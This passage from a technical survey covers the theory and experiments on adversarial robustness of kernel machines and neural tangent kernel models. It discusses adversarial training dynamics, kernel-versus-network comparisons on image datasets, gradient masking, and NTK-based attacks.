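As training continues, all the effective times grow without limit and the residuals go to zero. The predictions at new inputs depend only on the initial network and the current predictions at the training inputs, so once the labels are fitted, the network is the same function that ordinary training would have produced. Fu and Wang call this "AT degeneration" (AT for adversarial training) and argue that early stopping helps because it preserves the differences between the effective times.

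The derivation of this limit assumes a small attack, but the linearized model doesn't need that assumption. The quantity rᵀΘ⁻¹r falls at the rate 2rᵀMr. Since every m_i is at least 1, this rate is at least 2‖r‖², so the residuals vanish however strong the attack is.

The conclusion depends heavily on how the attack is modeled. Gradient ascent on a squared loss doesn't move from a point where the loss is zero, so the attack disappears once the model fits the clean labels. An attacker with a fixed radius can still increase the error at such a point if the model's gradient with respect to the input is not zero. In Hassani and Javanmard's model, fixed-radius adversarial training therefore ends at a different exact fit from ordinary training.

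The mechanism also requires the multipliers to differ between examples. If they are all equal, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training, only faster. In the infinite-width limit, κ_i depends only on the length of the input, so when all inputs have the same length and attack rate, the theory predicts no benefit from adversarial training at any stopping time.

### Learning how long to train on each example

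Fu and Wang's remedy, Adv-NTK, optimizes the effective times directly. It builds an infinitely wide network's predictor from one part of the data and treats the diagonal entries of T as trainable parameters, one for each example and class. It initializes these entries at zero and adjusts them to minimize squared error on held-out examples perturbed by a standard attack of limited radius. Each example can therefore have its own stopping time, instead of the single one that ordinary early stopping uses for all examples. The algorithm does not require the entries to be positive, so the result may not match any actual run of adversarial training.

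Experiments with Adv-NTK used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with 10,000 images to build the predictor and 2,000 to fit T. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. For five-layer fully connected networks, accuracy under attack was 29.0 percent with Adv-NTK, 16.2 percent with the ordinary NTK predictor, and 28.7 percent for a finite network at the end of adversarial training. For convolutional networks with three convolutional layers, the figures were 29.3, 5.0 and 18.3 percent, in the same order.

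Adv-NTK didn't beat the best finite network found during adversarial training. Fu and Wang suggest that the nonlinearity of finite networks makes them more robust. Several of the deepest finite networks ended at exactly 10 percent accuracy, the level of random guessing, so Adv-NTK's lead over them mostly reflects failed training.

The results show that adjusting the effective times can make an NTK predictor more robust, but they only weakly support degeneration as the cause of robust overfitting. A fully degenerated network should be about as fragile as the ordinary NTK predictor, but the three-layer fully connected network still reached 30.6 percent at the end of adversarial training, compared with 9.9 percent for that predictor. The network may not have trained long enough, or it may have left the lazy regime.

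Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, also study why adversarially trained networks can do well on clean test data but poorly under attack. According to Fu and Wang, in an earlier version of the paper a two-layer convolutional network gradually memorizes noise specific to individual training examples. That explanation relies on the network learning features, which a fixed NTK can't do.

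### Stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples

Sabelli derives the exact course of adversarial training in the limit of high input dimension d, for models that depend on the input through a single linear score and use a fresh example at every step. The inputs come from one or two Gaussian classes and have norm of order √d. The attack has a fixed Euclidean radius ε, and the number of steps is proportional to d. As d grows, the adversarial risk during training approaches the solution of a system of differential equations. In simulations of least squares and logistic regression, the risk came closer to this solution as d increased.

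For least squares with one class, the gradient of the adversarial risk shows where the adaptive learning rate and penalty come from. Let Σ be the input covariance, β the true weights, s the root mean square clean error, and q = ‖θ‖/s. Differentiating the risk formula for linear predictors, and dividing by 2, gives

(1 + √(2/π)·εq)·Σ(θ − β) + (ε² + √(2/π)·ε/q)·θ.

The first factor speeds up ordinary learning, and the second acts as a ridge penalty with the same form as the λ in Ribeiro and colleagues' algorithm. Both factors depend on the current model only through q, which Sabelli identifies as the key statistic of the dynamics.

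The limit of q, if it exists, determines the equivalent ridge penalty of the final model. For isotropic inputs, τ² = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and a vanishing learning rate, this penalty is about 0.56, which gives 0.64β, the best linear predictor under this attack.

Sabelli also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees that every step moves the weights closer to the minimizer of the adversarial risk. Ordinary least squares without label noise allows such a rate because each example's gradient vanishes at the true weights. In adversarial training, each example's gradient contains the factor |r| + ε‖θ‖, which stays positive even when the clean error r is zero, so random steps keep moving the weights even at the minimizer.

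The learning rate therefore has to adapt. Sabelli compares the Polyak step size, which moves the weights closest to the minimizer at each step, with the rate that lowers the adversarial risk most at the next step. The second rate can make less progress toward the minimizer, mainly because the input variances are unequal and the ridge penalty at the current weights differs from the penalty at the minimizer.

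## Tests on image data

Most of the theorems assume evenly spread inputs and numerical labels with a known amount of noise. Images are highly structured, and the usual task is classification, often with few wrong labels in the training set. Experiments on images can show which predictions hold outside the theorems' conditions, but a failed prediction there doesn't refute the theorem.

### Kernel machines and neural networks under attack

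*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared kernel classifiers with neural networks on five image datasets. FMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (handwritten digits) contain small grayscale images in ten classes. SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) contain color images and are harder to classify.

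The kernels come mainly from the two ends of the Matérn family. The Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ) has a sharp peak at x = x′, while the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)) is smooth there. The length scale σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Yadav and colleagues used each kernel in ridge regression, logistic regression and a support vector machine, choosing the settings with the best accuracy on clean validation images.

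Some attacks change each pixel by up to ε, where ε is between 0.1/255 and 55/255 of the pixel range. Others move the whole image by a Euclidean distance of up to 6 in the ten-class tests and 8 in the tests on pairs of classes. For a 784-pixel image, changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a distance of 28 × 8/255 ≈ 0.88. With ε fixed, this distance grows like √d, as in the fixed-fraction attacks on which the sensitivity measure is based. The main attack method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes 100 small steps that increase the loss and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

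Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. The table gives percentages under the PGD attack for kernel ridge regression with the Laplacian kernel and for two convolutional networks after ordinary training, the small LeNet and the much larger WideResNet.

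| Dataset | ε | Laplacian kernel | LeNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 0 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 93.6 |
| FMNIST | 8/255 | 66.3 | 26.9 | 0.0 |
| FMNIST | 20/255 | 30.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| KMNIST | 0 | 92.6 | 95.5 | 98.6 |
| KMNIST | 8/255 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 95.0 |
| KMNIST | 20/255 | 69.5 | 57.6 | 30.7 |
| QMNIST | 0 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| QMNIST | 8/255 | 96.5 | 96.4 | 98.3 |
| QMNIST | 20/255 | 89.6 | 79.7 | 75.9 |

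Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are natively more robust than neural networks. The kernel has a large advantage on FMNIST. On KMNIST and QMNIST, however, the WideResNet is the most robust of the three at 8/255, and the kernel leads only under stronger attacks.

Gaussian logistic regression was the most robust to strong attacks. On KMNIST, under attacks of size 40/255, it kept 73.4 percent accuracy, compared with 28.0 percent for an adversarially trained LeNet and 12.5 percent for Gaussian ridge regression. Its clean accuracy was usually lower than that of the other models. Adversarial training that penalized both the gradient at the training images and the function's norm made Gaussian logistic regression even more robust. Hassani and Javanmard's training has no equivalent of the norm penalty.

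The robustness advantage of kernel machines shrinks on harder images. On SVHN, Laplacian ridge regression was about as robust as a fully connected network. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes tested, by up to 4 percent. But LeNet matched the kernel machines under Euclidean attacks and did better under per-pixel attacks.

On SVHN, the most robust model was a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly refits the kernel after stretching the input directions in which the model's output changes fastest. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale 0.05, this feature learning raised clean accuracy from 62.6 to 82.5 percent but lowered robust accuracy against perturbations of size 8/255 from 34.4 to 21.3 percent. Theory for a fixed kernel can't describe this effect, because feature learning changes the kernel.

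Yadav and colleagues also suggest that fitting the training data exactly, or nearly so, may be compatible with robustness. Their results don't contradict the theorems about interpolation, because most of those theorems derive the harm from label noise. QMNIST can't contain much label noise, since the Laplacian kernel classifies 98 percent of its clean test images correctly. The study did not test the effect of label noise directly, which would have required adding wrong labels and measuring how fast robust accuracy fell.

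### Length scale, smoothness and the ridge penalty

For the Laplacian kernel, a shorter length scale generally increased robust accuracy under strong attacks but sometimes reduced clean accuracy. For the Gaussian kernel, the effect was less regular and varied more between datasets. Rougher kernels were more robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, but smoothness made little difference on FMNIST.

The built-in ridge penalty κ of high-dimensional kernels may explain the effect of the length scale. For evenly spread inputs of length 1 and σ = 1, κ is about 3.4 for the Laplacian kernel and 0.72 for the Gaussian. Halving σ raises these values to about 10 and 12, so a shorter length scale regularizes more strongly with either kernel. The effect of roughness is less clear, because the Laplacian kernel has the larger penalty at σ = 1 but the smaller one at σ = 0.5. Images aren't evenly spread, so these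 values can at best indicate the direction of an effect.

The built-in penalty may also explain why small values of the explicit ridge penalty λ had little effect. For the Laplacian kernel at σ = 1, λ = 0.01 raises the total penalty only from 3.40 to 3.46, whereas λ = 1 raises it to about 9.2. Yadav and colleagues found that small and moderate penalties left accuracy largely unchanged. Larger penalties improved robustness to strong attacks on FMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, with some loss of clean accuracy. They gave no consistent benefit on SVHN.

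No single penalty was best across all datasets and attack sizes. This is expected from the exact theory for linear regression, where the best penalty depends on the noise, the number of examples per dimension and the attack radius.

In classification, shrinking all class scores by the same factor does not change any prediction, so the penalty can raise robust accuracy only by changing the shape of the decision boundary.

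Rough kernels were more robust in these tests, even though Ribeiro and colleagues' guarantees are weaker for rougher kernels. Those guarantees can be very loose.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are uninformative or misleading, so that gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby. This makes robust accuracy look too high. To check for it, Yadav and colleagues used SPSA, an attack that needs only the model's outputs. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at x + aΔ and x − aΔ, where a is a small step and Δ is a random vector of plus and minus ones, and averaging over several such vectors.

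SPSA was weaker than PGD against the exact kernel machines, the Gaussian random features and the networks, so it gave no sign of masking in those models. It was much stronger than PGD against the Laplacian random features. The following results are for models trained on KMNIST with cross-entropy loss, the loss used in logistic regression.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | SPSA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
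| Exact Laplacian kernel | 92.3 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| 50,000 Laplacian random features | 89.4 | 84.6 | 30.1 |

The random features model is about as robust as the exact kernel under the PGD attack, but the SPSA attack reduces its accuracy to 30 percent. The two models differ by only 3 percentage points in clean accuracy, so a random approximation can come close to a kernel's predictions but have very different gradients.

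Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the distribution of the random frequencies. Random features for these kernels are waves such as cos(w·x). The Laplacian kernel requires frequencies w from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, so a few waves oscillate extremely fast. The gradient at a point mostly reflects these fast waves, so it poorly predicts how the function changes over the length of the attack. Gaussian features include some fast waves too, but PGD can recover from their effect on the gradient over several steps.

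All gradient-based robust accuracies for Laplacian random features are therefore unreliable, including the apparently excellent results on FMNIST after cross-entropy training and the comparisons on pairs of classes, which used only PGD. For the other models, the check rules out severe masking but not milder forms, because SPSA is a weak attack. With 16 random vectors in 784 dimensions, its estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient.

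### More random features

In the ten-class tests, Yadav and colleagues varied the number of random features N from 10,000 to 60,000. With Gaussian features, robust accuracy rose steadily with N for both squared and cross-entropy loss, under both PGD and SPSA attacks. It also rose with Laplacian features and cross-entropy loss, even under SPSA.

The theory of ordinary training suggests two reasons. More features can represent the classes better, which also raises clean accuracy, and they bring the random kernel closer to the exact one. For Gaussian features, the random error in each kernel value shrinks like 1/√N, or by a factor of about 2.4 over this range. As this error shrinks, so does the part of the model's slope that comes only from the random draw.

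Laplacian features with squared loss are the exception. Their clean accuracy improved with N, but their robust accuracy varied erratically. Heavy tails may again be part of the cause, because the squared length of a Cauchy frequency has no finite mean, and its average over N draws therefore tends to grow with N. Heavy tails can't be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy training uses the same kind of features. Yadav and colleagues leave the role of the loss open.

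Yadav and colleagues argue that these results cast doubt on the practical validity of Hassani and Javanmard's finding that overparameterization hurts robustness, and suggest that its assumption of isotropic features is too pessimistic. But the difference in training is a simpler explanation. Hassani and Javanmard's rising risk curves are for adversarial training without a ridge penalty, whereas Yadav and colleagues used ordinary training with one. For ordinary training with a tuned penalty, the same Gaussian model predicts that a very wide network does better than one with N = n, as long as the attack isn't too strong.

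The experiment also provides little evidence about extreme width. Each of the three datasets has 60,000 training images, so N reached roughly n but never went far beyond it. The theorem that extra width can't make random features robust when the activation has a nonzero mean slope is about widths well above n.

### Sensitivity on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Bombari and colleagues also measured sensitivity on images, using two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. As in their simulations, they trained random features and NTK models of increasing width on 400, 800 or 1,600 examples.

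Tanh gave higher sensitivity than the quadratic activation x² on both datasets, as it did on Gaussian inputs. Softplus and cosine showed a similar contrast. The choice of activation therefore seems to affect sensitivity on real images too.

The images meet only some of the theorems' conditions. Preprocessing can center them and scale them to equal norm, and 1,600 examples is well below d^(3/2), which is about 22,000 for MNIST. But two classes of images form a mixture with a few dominant directions, which may not satisfy isoperimetry. The lower bound for random features is also proportional to the standard deviation of the label noise, so it is small when the labels are nearly clean. If tanh models are steep on such data, much of the steepness probably comes from fitting the classes rather than the noise.

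An even activation may hurt performance less on images than on Gaussian inputs. It forces the NTK model to give x and −x the same output, but the negative of an image is rarely in the dataset. The published plots show only sensitivity, though, so they don't show whether the less sensitive models classify well or withstand an actual attack.

### Kernel attacks on trained networks

If a network is close to its NTK, an attacker should be able to find its weaknesses from the kernel alone. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this with the one-step attack

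x − εy·sign(∇f_t(x)),

where y is the label (±1) and f_t is the NTK predictor after training time t. Computing it requires the training data and the architecture but not the network's trained weights.

The experiments used two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, trained on MNIST and on car and airplane images from CIFAR-10 with squared loss and a small learning rate. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Throughout training, the kernel's loss gradients aligned closely with those of the networks. The kernel attack lowered accuracy about as much as a one-step attack on the network, and both attacks eventually reduced accuracy to zero.

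This is good evidence that NTK theory can describe both the predictions and the input gradients of a lazily trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the initial output from their measurements, so their results don't show how fragile the random initial function is. They call for more study of the transfer across architectures and datasets.

They then split the NTK predictor into components, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. The components with the largest eigenvalues, which training fits first, tended to be robust, while many of those fitted later were useful for classification but easy to attack. This is consistent with the theoretical argument for early stopping. But keeping only the most robust components didn't produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust on ten-class MNIST.

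Outside the lazy regime, the kernel changes during training. In a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it changed rapidly at first. In adversarial training it moved further from its initial value than in ordinary training, settled sooner, and had more of its weight in its largest eigenvalues. A theory based on the initial kernel does not capture these early changes. When Tsilivis and Kempe froze the kernel after 25 or 50 epochs, adversarial training continued but seemed to stagnate, and freezing it earlier left a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy.

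The survey *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) lists only one other prominent family of NTK-based attacks, which alters the training data instead of the test inputs. According to the survey, Tsilivis and Kempe's attack performs almost as well as PGD, although their transfer experiment compared it with a one-step attack.

More recent work suggests that some architectures stay far from their kernels. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) compares trained networks with their NTK predictors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at widths from 4 to 4,096. It tests an ordinary two-layer ReLU network and a network that first passes the data through a simplified attention layer. For the attention network, the width required for kernel behavior grows like κ⁶·n log n, where κ is now a condition number that measures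 how unevenly the data vary across directions. When κ = 10, κ⁶ is already a million. The uneven structure of images, which most of the robustness theorems leave out, can thus also prevent a network from behaving like its kernel. Hou and colleagues leave open whether their results on early stopping extend to networks of finite width or to networks whose kernel changes during training.
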